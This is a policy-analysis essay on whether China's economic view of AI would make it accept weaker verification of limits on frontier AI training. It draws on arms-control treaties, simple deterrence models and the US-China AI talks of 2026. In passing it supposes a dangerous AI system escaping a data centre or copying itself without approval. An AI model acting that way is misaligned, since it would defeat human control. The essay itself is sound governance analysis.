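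Three days later the national legislature's standing committee finished its session without passing an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, as well as a revised Water Law. The committee had not missed a deadline, since Wang had given no date for an AI bill.

More specific rules are moving faster. On 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft with twelve measures on data for AI, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). The draft would clarify how developers may lawfully use data for training, encourage them to pay for it, and require controls on risks from their models' outputs. Local legislatures are also drafting AI laws, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as trials that could prepare the way for more forward-looking safety regulation.

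## The argument from an economic view of AI to looser verification demands

The official framing suggests that AI's benefits will come gradually, as factories and hospitals learn to use it. If so, one secret training run by a rival should do China limited harm, and Beijing could accept a limit on frontier training even if inspectors were likely to miss some violations.

Few writers, if any, appear to have made this argument about China in print. Baker (2023) comes closest in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, arguing that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security is a fairly low priority. Baker is writing about states in general, and adds that the difference may shrink as the dangers become more pressing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the parties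 to an agreement hold similar beliefs about AI's risks and economic benefits, so it doesn't cover two governments that disagree about what AI will do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that imperfect verification would be enough for governments that all considered AI both decisive and extremely dangerous.

### Adequate verification

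No inspection system catches everything, so arms controllers ask whether it catches what matters in time. Gottemoeller, who helped negotiate New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, takes this standard from Paul Nitze, an American Cold War negotiator. In *The New START Verification Regime* (2020), she writes that monitoring must detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage.

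American officials have disagreed about how small a violation they need to catch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted to catch lesser violations too, because a Soviet Union that broke treaties at will would do political harm even if it gained no military advantage. In practice the two standards were similar. Nitze told senators in 1988 that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, gave him high but not perfect confidence.

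The INF Treaty also shows how a violation can go undetected and do little harm. The CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* conceded that the Soviets might hide a missile on their territory. But they could not test it, train troops to use it or maintain its bases without the United States noticing, and without those things the missile had little military value. Similarly, a secretly trained AI model whose value is economic raises a country's output only once thousands of firms use it, and by then outsiders would know. A tool for breaking into military networks is the exception, since it needs few users.

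Fred Iklé, later head of the American arms control agency, argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that catching a violation is useless without a response. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's distinction between two military responses. A restorative response returns the injured country to where it would have been without the treaty, for example by restarting its own frontier training. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before. Iklé thought the threat of restoration alone would deter few violators, since one that was caught would only be back where it started.

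*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites International Atomic Energy Agency modelling standards that aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. Anyone who thinks a secret training run is as dangerous as a secret bomb would presumably want a similar chance of detecting such a run.

### A model of acceptance

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the size of the danger affects the checks a state needs. It has four quantities:

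- *B* is the benefit the state gets from the agreement.
- *q* is the chance that the rival cheats.
- *L* is the state's loss if the rival cheats undetected.
- *p* is the chance of detecting cheating in time.

Assume that timely detection prevents the whole loss, that the state keeps *B* either way, and that having no agreement is worth zero. The agreement is then worth *B − q(1 − p)L*, and the state accepts it if:

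*p ≥ 1 − B/(qL)*

The right-hand side is the required detection probability. With *B* = 10 and *q* = 0.2, it depends on *L* as follows:

| Loss from undetected cheating (*L*) | Expected loss with no checks (*qL*) | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 8 | None |

In the middle row, the expected loss without checks is twice the benefit, so the checks have to prevent half of that loss. In the last row, the benefit is larger than the expected loss, so the state would sign without any verification. With these numbers, it would do so whenever *L* is 50 or less.

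States have signed such agreements. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which cut American and Russian nuclear warheads, had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it, which amounts to a low *q*. He also said that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's, so a Russian violation would not have required an American response, which amounts to a low *L*. But the treaty only formalized cuts that both countries had already announced, whereas a limit on frontier training would require a government to stop its companies from doing something they want to do.

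The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* uses similar factors to describe the opposite extreme. In its worst case, the treaty is hard to verify, the partner has cheated before, and the injured state has little ability to deny the cheater its gains. The treaty also severely restricts what the injured state may do.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, developed a more elaborate model for limits on nuclear tests. The inspecting state does not know whether its partner will always comply, always cheat, or comply only if cheating is risky. Weissenberger derived the conditions under which the inspecting state should not verify at all, and found that calls for less verification make sense when the partner is very likely to comply.

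Weissenberger's model also includes false alarms, which the simple version above leaves out. A state that treats every doubtful seismic reading as an illegal test will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent partners. Data-centre inspectors would face the same trade-off, because they could mistake a large permitted job, such as serving millions of customers, for a forbidden training run. Even a state with a very large *L* might therefore not choose the most sensitive monitoring.

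### The four premises

The argument that Beijing would accept lighter checks needs all of these to be true:

1. China's leaders believe the official framing.
2. That belief implies a small *L*.
3. A small *L* lowers the required detection probability.
4. Chinese negotiators act on the lower requirement.

The evidence on what China's leaders believe is mixed. The state supports AGI research but has not organised a crash programme, and Brookings finds that Chinese AI companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. The argument holds only if the leaders are nearly certain that *L* is low. Suppose they are 90% sure that *L* is 40 but see a 10% chance that it is 1,000. Their expected *L* is 136, and the required detection probability is about 0.63. With these two values of *L*, they need some verification if they see more than about a 1% chance of the larger loss.

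Politicians may not weigh small chances this carefully, and a leadership confident in its economic strategy might ignore them. Defence planners are less likely to. According to the Congressional Research Service, Americans in the 1970s and 1980s imagined elaborate ways the Soviet Union might hide missiles, and negotiators then designed inspections to catch them. Chinese military planners could do the same for hidden training runs.

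### Whether gradual spread means a small loss

Katzke and Futerman support the step from the economic framing to a small *L*. They write that if AI spread through economies as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because other states could probably keep up by developing and adopting AI themselves. They think superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it caused an extremely rapid jump in military power and could undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese official who doubted either condition could put *L* well below the catastrophic level, even without accepting the rest of the economic framing.

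But *L* can be large even without a decisive advantage. A secret model that found flaws in China's power grid or command networks could do great damage in a crisis, and the economic framing gives no basis for judging how likely that is. Self-improving AI could also turn a lead of a few months into one of several years before it affected China's factories.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines the most extreme version of this worry. Agreements that rely only on verification would become unstable if major states thought a rival might risk catastrophic damage to gain a decisive advantage. The paper adds that with nearly real-time monitoring, a cheater would have to complete its decisive action very quickly, perhaps within hours. Officials who expect AI to take years to change an economy will probably doubt that such speed is possible.

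This belief about speed helps the argument in a way the acceptance model does not capture, because inspectors with more time are more likely to find a violation before it is too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the "critical time". If monitors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret run, their chance of finding it is 27% within three months and 92% within two years. A government that thinks a rival needs two years to benefit from cheating could therefore accept a monitoring system that would be too slow for a government that fears three months is enough.

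But the deadline may shorten while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development by two countries that continue to add computing power. Because their stock of chips grows while their AI stands still, a secret programme moves faster the later it starts. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it began cheating after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. If monitors had a 10% chance of discovering the programme each month, their chance of finding it in time would fall from 72% for cheating that began at the start to about 45% for cheating that began after two years.

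China would have more reason to worry about the leader cheating, since *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead. Gan does not calculate how long a leader's secret advance would take to become decisive. He assumes 12 months in his main example and notes that this period could shrink as computing power grows.

A cheat will also look for the least monitored route. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment, but these help only if they cover the route the cheat chooses. A 95% chance of spotting a violation in declared data centres adds little if inspectors have only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared one.

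### When the benefit shrinks too

A small *L* lowers the required detection probability only if *B* and *q* stay the same. But the belief that makes *L* small may also make the agreement less valuable. An official who sees frontier models as useful industrial tools that pose no special danger has little reason to limit them. If *B* falls from 10 to 1 while *L* falls from 1,000 to 100, the required detection probability is still 0.95. If Beijing thinks the limit would cost more in lost growth than it would gain, *B* is negative, and no amount of verification would make the agreement worth signing.

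Fear of losing control of AI could give China a separate reason to want a limit, even if it doubted that any state could win a race. But this fear also raises *L*, which weakens the argument for looser verification. If a dangerous system might escape from an American data centre, a secret American run threatens China whether or not it makes America more powerful.

Other benefits would raise *B* without raising *L*. The United States might, for instance, relax its chip controls in return for China's signature, and China might value calmer relations or a pause that gave its developers time to catch up on chips. The argument therefore works best if China sees little danger in frontier training but wants something else from the deal.

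Katzke and Futerman start from the danger of the race instead. They model the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their description.) Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other state will hold back too. A more dangerous race lowers that threshold, so verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

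In the acceptance model, shared fear of this kind raises *B* and lowers *q*. With *L* still at 1,000, a *B* of 40 and a *q* of 0.05 give a required detection probability of only 0.2. A frightened government could therefore accept weaker checks than a calm one. The two arguments are compatible because Katzke and Futerman change the benefit and the rival's incentives, while the argument from the economic framing changes only the loss. But their result means that one cannot infer China's verification demand from its view of AI's power alone.

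### The rival's beliefs

China's view of AI also does not determine *q*, the probability that the United States cheats. If *L* is 100, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the required detection probability from 0.5 to 0.875. Beijing has some reason to expect a high *q*, since American politicians and companies often describe AI as a race with one winner. The White House named the talks that the two countries agreed to in September the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese official who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would still have to plan for an opponent who took it seriously.

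A rival that believes in superintelligence may also fear it and so have less reason to cheat, but fear does not guarantee restraint. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it decides to go ahead.

Verification can change *q*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress pushes states to deploy AI early. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was far from AGI, the leader could slow down and work on safety. By this reasoning, Beijing could make American cheating less likely by letting inspectors confirm how far behind China was. Asking for light checks on both sides might make the United States more nervous and less trustworthy.

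### Deterring the rival

The acceptance model treats *q* as a fixed number, but a government decides whether to cheat partly by its chance of getting caught. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, study this as a game between an inspector and an inspected party that may gain by breaking the rules. In a simple version, the rival gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *S* if it is caught, both compared with keeping the agreement. It complies if:

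*p ≥ G/(G + S)*

A 50% chance of detection is enough if the gain and the penalty are equal, but the chance must be 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. With no penalty, only certain detection would work. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

China's own *L* does not appear in this formula. If Americans expect a huge gain from being first to superintelligence, deterring them takes a high chance of detection, even if the Chinese consider that expectation absurd. In the baseline of Gan's model, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the cheat, mutual restraint 2.5 and an open race 1.0. *G* is therefore 0.7 and *S* is 1.5, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. These payoffs assume each country values strategic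 control at 4. If the potential cheat valued it at 10, the required chance of detection would rise to about 54% under Gan's formulas.

Beijing's beliefs also matter because Beijing would have to impose the penalty. Roberts observes that treaty partners may be unwilling to enforce a treaty when the cheating does not endanger them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's violations. If China publicly insisted that a lead in frontier AI did not matter much, American officials might doubt that it would react strongly to a secret training run. A small *L* could then mean a small *S*, and deterrence would need more detection rather than less.

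The same thing happens in Gan's model, where the injured country punishes cheating by restarting its own programme. Restarting costs money and increases the risk of catastrophe, so the threat is credible only if the injured country values strategic control enough. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threat is no longer credible and doesn't deter cheating once that value falls below about 2.7.

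Beijing has other ways to punish a violation. In 2025, it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A similar threat could deter an AI violation even if China does not care about winning an AI race. But Iklé doubted that economic sanctions would last, because the injured country often has other interests it does not want to endanger.

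A different part of Gan's analysis best supports the economic argument. A chance of detection high enough to deter cheating still leaves a lot of risk if deterrence fails. In the baseline, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of getting away with it. Cutting that to 10% at the start of a pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, but neither country would accept more than about 0.056. In this example, a government that considers a successful secret advance intolerable would therefore find no agreement acceptable, while one that considers it merely unfortunate could settle for deterrence and sign. If Beijing's economic view of AI is sincere, it could be the second kind of government.

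### From requirement to negotiating position

Even if the leaders privately needed little verification, their diplomats might ask for a lot. According to the foreword to Krass's 1985 book on verification, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable. A ministry that disliked a training limit could demand impossible inspections and let the talks fail. A government could also ask for more access than it needed, either to have something to give up later or to learn a rival's secrets.

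Distrust can have the same effect. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues, from an American perspective, against signing any formal limits on AI with China. It points to the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, while other members refrained. Chinese officials could apply the same lesson to Washington. A leader who had signed a treaty with weak checks would find a secret violation humiliating, even if it did the country little harm.

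The number of inspections is also a poor measure of what a state demands. New START replaced the earlier treaty's 12 types of inspection with two, and critics called it weak. But its inspectors could count the warheads on individual missiles, whereas the earlier treaty assumed that each American submarine missile carried eight, although some carried no more than four. Gottemoeller argues that checks should fit the limits of the particular treaty, so a short list of inspections from Beijing would not prove that it was willing to let violations go undetected.

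### Demanding checks and accepting them

In most agreements between equals, a state has to accept the same inspections it demands of others. The United States could have asked for the right under the INF Treaty to inspect any place in the Soviet Union at any time, with no Soviet right of refusal. The CIA explained that giving Soviet inspectors the same right on American territory was not in the country's interests. The United States accepted a greater chance of missing a hidden missile to protect its own secrets.

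China might do the same, and here the economic framing could matter more than it does through *L*. Katzke and Futerman draw on two studies of why arms control so often fails. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that this is hardest when civilian and military versions of a technology look alike and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy and armed forces. AI Plus is a plan to embed AI as widely as possible. An inspector at a Chinese data centre might see data from a steelmaker, a hospital or an arms company along with the training logs. Such visits may be hard to avoid for now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible,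 but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because they would need the largest data centres and would not yet have a role in the economy. States could also keep military computing away from the training clusters. This would be harder for a country that used the same scarce chips for training and everyday services. If China refused intrusive inspections at home and asked for few abroad, outsiders could easily mistake its secrecy for a relaxed view of AI.

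A shortage of computing power could also push China the other way, toward demanding mostly one-way verification of American development. With few frontier clusters, China would have less to show inspectors and more to learn about its rival. It could sincerely regard AI as an economic tool and still insist on strict checks, because a limit that restrained only the side that was behind would be worthless.

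At least one Chinese scholar has publicly asked for strong verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University rejects the idea that countries must build trust before they cooperate, arguing that Cold War arms control worked without trust. Dong calls for AI checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong also praises Xi's pairing of shared prosperity and common security, so a Chinese writer can evidently accept the official account of AI's benefits and still demand proof of safety. The article is a signed opinion, so it is not evidence of the government's position.

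### What Beijing might want checked instead

An economic view of AI may change what a government wants to verify more than how strictly it wants to verify it. A government that cared little about a rival's training runs could still care about its own chip supply, the AI products entering its market and military uses of AI.

| Subject | Why it would matter to such a government | What it could check |
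|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | AI Plus needs processors for factories and services | Whether promised chips arrive and keep working |
| Deployment | Unsafe models could harm users and slow adoption | Test results and records of what models did |
| Military use | AI could threaten China without any lead in general intelligence | Very little, with current methods |

Chip supplies would be the easiest for China to monitor, since its companies would know at once if a shipment failed to arrive. The United States would find it harder to ensure that chips sold for factories did not end up in a secret training cluster, and might ask for devices that report a chip's location or use. If the Chinese government wanted the chips badly enough, it could then accept closer monitoring of its own training than it had ever demanded of the United States.

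Dong Ting's proposals mostly concern deployment. Independent testers would examine a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could use cryptography to confirm those records without seeing the model's weights or data. These checks suit a government that wants its industries to use AI safely. They would detect a secretly trained model only if its developer submitted it for testing or used it under the agreed system.

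Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests an official dialogue on military use of AI that builds on the November 2024 understanding about AI in nuclear command. Checking compliance would be much harder than holding a dialogue. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell missile types apart by measuring their neutron emissions. AI has no comparable physical signature that reveals what a system will do, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute. Training is easier to check because it requires chips and electricity, which inspectors can measure. If Beijing worried mainly about military AI, it would most want to verify military use, which is currently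 the hardest thing for inspectors to check.

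## What China has asked for and accepted in talks on AI and arms control

China was negotiating over inspections of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons long before anyone proposed inspecting AI. Officials in Beijing could not have thought a hidden violation involving such weapons harmless, so those talks show how China handles verification when the stakes are high. If Chinese diplomats behave the same way in talks on AI, their behaviour is poor evidence that they think the stakes are low.

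### Inspections in three weapons treaties

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The treaty allows two main kinds of inspection. In a routine inspection, staff of an international organisation based in The Hague check a plant that the member state has declared. In a challenge inspection, one member accuses another, and inspectors go to the suspected site at short notice unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop them. China has received hundreds of routine inspections. It also accepted challenge inspections, but warned other members not to abuse them. No country has ever requested one.

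Chinese officials soon had an example of what they feared. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in the Gulf for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise.

In the negotiations that produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States wanted countries to be able to use their own satellites and other intelligence to justify an inspection. China objected that this favoured the states with the best spying equipment. The two also disagreed about how many members of the treaty's 51-seat council should have to approve an inspection. A draft required a simple majority of 26, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. They settled on 30.

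In some respects, China wanted more detection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty than other governments did. It proposed adding satellites and sensors for electromagnetic pulses to the treaty's international monitoring network, so that all members would share data that only a few could collect alone. Other governments turned this down, partly because of the cost. China agreed to host 11 of the network's stations. Like the United States, it has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

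The Biological Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1984, has no inspectors. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. China has called for a binding protocol ever since. It publicly asks for more verification than the United States wants, but it has risked little by doing so, because American opposition has also kept foreign inspectors out of Chinese laboratories.

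### Nuclear arms and who should go first

China has refused to negotiate nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty since his first term, and China has consistently rejected one on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. If each country gave up 500 warheads, the United States and Russia would lose at most a tenth of their arsenals and China about four-fifths.

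China has said it would join nuclear arms reductions after the countries with the largest arsenals made deep cuts. In 1982 it told the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union should stop testing and building nuclear weapons and halve their arsenals before the other nuclear powers made cuts. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join talks the next day if the United States came down to China's level.

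Secrecy is another reason to refuse. A country with few nuclear weapons relies partly on hiding them, because an enemy that knew all their locations might try to destroy them in one attack. Inspectors would need to know at least some of those locations. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal more and still be confident that enough would survive.

China is more open about its civilian nuclear industry. It lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect sites China has selected, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an additional reporting agreement with the agency into force.

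The State Council's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 calls for the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make deep cuts first, and for those cuts to be verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It treats AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a new field of international security, and calls for prudent military use of AI and human control over weapons. It does not propose a limit on training frontier AI models or a way to verify such a limit.

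A Chinese paper on military AI, submitted to a UN arms control conference in 2021, also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Chinese arms control officials were therefore discussing AI as a possible source of military dominance while the economic plans described it as an engine of growth.

Across these talks, China has asked the strongest state to disarm first. It has accepted routine visits by an international body to declared sites, but has been wary of surprise visits based on a rival's intelligence. A similar approach to AI would mean starting with American laboratories and sending international inspectors to data centres declared by governments. Those inspectors would probably miss a secret training run at an undeclared site. Beijing could therefore propose fairly weak checks even if it greatly feared such a run.

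### AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They announced no agreement, and the Chinese side used the meeting to object to American technology restrictions. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it includes no means of verification. Any serious check would require each country to open its nuclear command systems to the other.

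The next agreements came under Trump, who met Xi three times in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed a protocol to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Such a protocol would not require either government to check on the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the summit made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

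The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US-China AI dialogue under Trump. The dialogue took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trade officials like these can bargain over chips and tariffs, but they do not usually design inspections.

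Four days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that the right approach was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Taken literally, this leaves little room for verification, but Xi may only have been criticising American chip controls. He also called for joint action against the misuse of AI, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the call afterwards, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

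The visit produced the agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives China's list of outcomes, puts both in one entry. According to the same list, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American fact sheet announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Before the summit, Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. The fact sheet did not define an incident, however, so neither side can accuse the other of failing to report one.

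Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help each government understand the other's test results but, like mutual recognition, would not reveal a secret training run.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ on what the leaders agreed about AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Reuters reports only that Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the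 next day that the two had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

The Chinese readout omits both the guardrails and the military agreement. Its Chinese-language version, but not the English one, includes a proposal by Trump for closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". Beijing used the American term only when summarizing Trump's words.

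The table compares what the two governments had said publicly about the September and November meetings.

| Subject | Chinese accounts | American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Yes, on AI's risks and benefits | Yes, on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing of test methods | Not mentioned | Expected by Bessent |
| Human control | Over AI in general | Over military decisions in particular |
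| Guardrails | Not mentioned | Trump says both leaders favour them |
| Limits on frontier training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Verification | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Xi's general call for human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. If a Chinese drone swarm chose its own targets next year, Beijing could say it had never published a promise on the subject.

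The nuclear talks in Shenzhen the same day had a similar result. China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and did not mention negotiations on cuts. A government commits to much less by talking about risk than by accepting a limit. The new AI arrangements may still be useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more durable.

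### Proposals to slow down

China has not had to respond to an official American offer to limit frontier training, because the prominent calls for a slowdown have come from American company heads and researchers. If China had wanted a limit itself, it would have had nobody to negotiate it with. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

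The closest China has come to an official reaction is the foreign ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering", made in reply to the essay by Anthropic's chief executive. Chinese state media and commentators have been more openly suspicious. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever happened in the talks.

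US chip controls make it harder to persuade China to slow AI development. In Shanghai in July, several Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because developers who lack it are more likely to skimp on testing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

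China's interest in a limit on AI would depend heavily on its design. If both countries froze their AI at its current level, China would remain behind. A common ceiling near China's current level would instead require American developers to stop while Chinese ones caught up, the AI equivalent of Fu Cong's condition for nuclear talks. Beijing would have reason to want strict verification of such a ceiling, because at first only the United States would be giving anything up.

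The request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. He also heard requests for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and for chances to invest in the United States. He does not list inspections of American laboratories among these priorities. This is some of the better evidence that China worries little about secret American training. But his contacts were people around an industry conference, and a government racing towards AGI would also want TSMC's chips.

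### The questioning of Nvidia

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible security risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and that American experts had claimed Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained "backdoors", hidden means of access or control.

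The lawmakers wanted to catch smugglers, but similar technology could help verify a training limit. In one method, a chip exchanges signals with a server whose position is known. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

*maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Other proposed devices would record how much a chip computes or how many chips work together, which could reveal a large training run.

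The Nvidia episode suggests that China would resist such devices if an American company built them and American officials could read or control them. A device that can locate a chip also reveals a data centre's location to a rival. One that can switch the chip off could stop hospitals and factories as well as a training run. AI Plus increases that danger by making more of the economy depend on AI chips.

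The regulator may also have wanted to help Chinese chip makers, which gain when customers distrust Nvidia. Beijing has since limited imports of the better H200 to protect them, and in November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s. Security fears and industrial policy would both lead Beijing to discourage the use of American chips, so its treatment of Nvidia cannot show which mattered more.

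The episode also does not show what China would demand of others. The tracking that worried the regulator would have let Americans monitor China and given China nothing in return. Beijing might respond differently to a device that also monitored American chips and that engineers from both countries had designed and could take apart. Such a scheme would also have to cover Huawei's chips, because Chinese developers could otherwise train models on them without being detected.

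### What Chinese scientists and scholars propose

Some Chinese scientists want much more verification than their government has asked for. Several have signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers:

- **Beijing, March 2024.** The participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They asked governments to register training runs above set thresholds of computing power or ability.
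- **Venice, September 2024.** They called for research into ways for states to check the safety claims of developers and of other states, while protecting privacy and security.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** They asked for red lines that were global and verifiable, and for an international body to coordinate national AI safety authorities.

Registering training runs would go further than anything in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, although each government would register only the runs in its own territory. The red lines would be harder to check because they concern what a model does, and inspectors cannot learn that by counting chips.

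In Shanghai in July 2026, several people told Graylin and colleagues, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA. Under a more modest plan from a session on AGI, countries that do not trust each other would keep their own laws but share a vocabulary for incidents, a format for reports and thresholds for deciding which incidents were urgent. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to avoid dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries. Using shared tests and recognising each other's results would help with enforcement.

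Many of the people who make these proposals have influence, but they sign as individuals and have no authority to commit China. Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has signed statements from the dialogues. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor who has taken part, has chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. The government has let them meet foreign colleagues in Beijing and Shanghai, which suggests that it tolerates the discussion and may want to learn from it.

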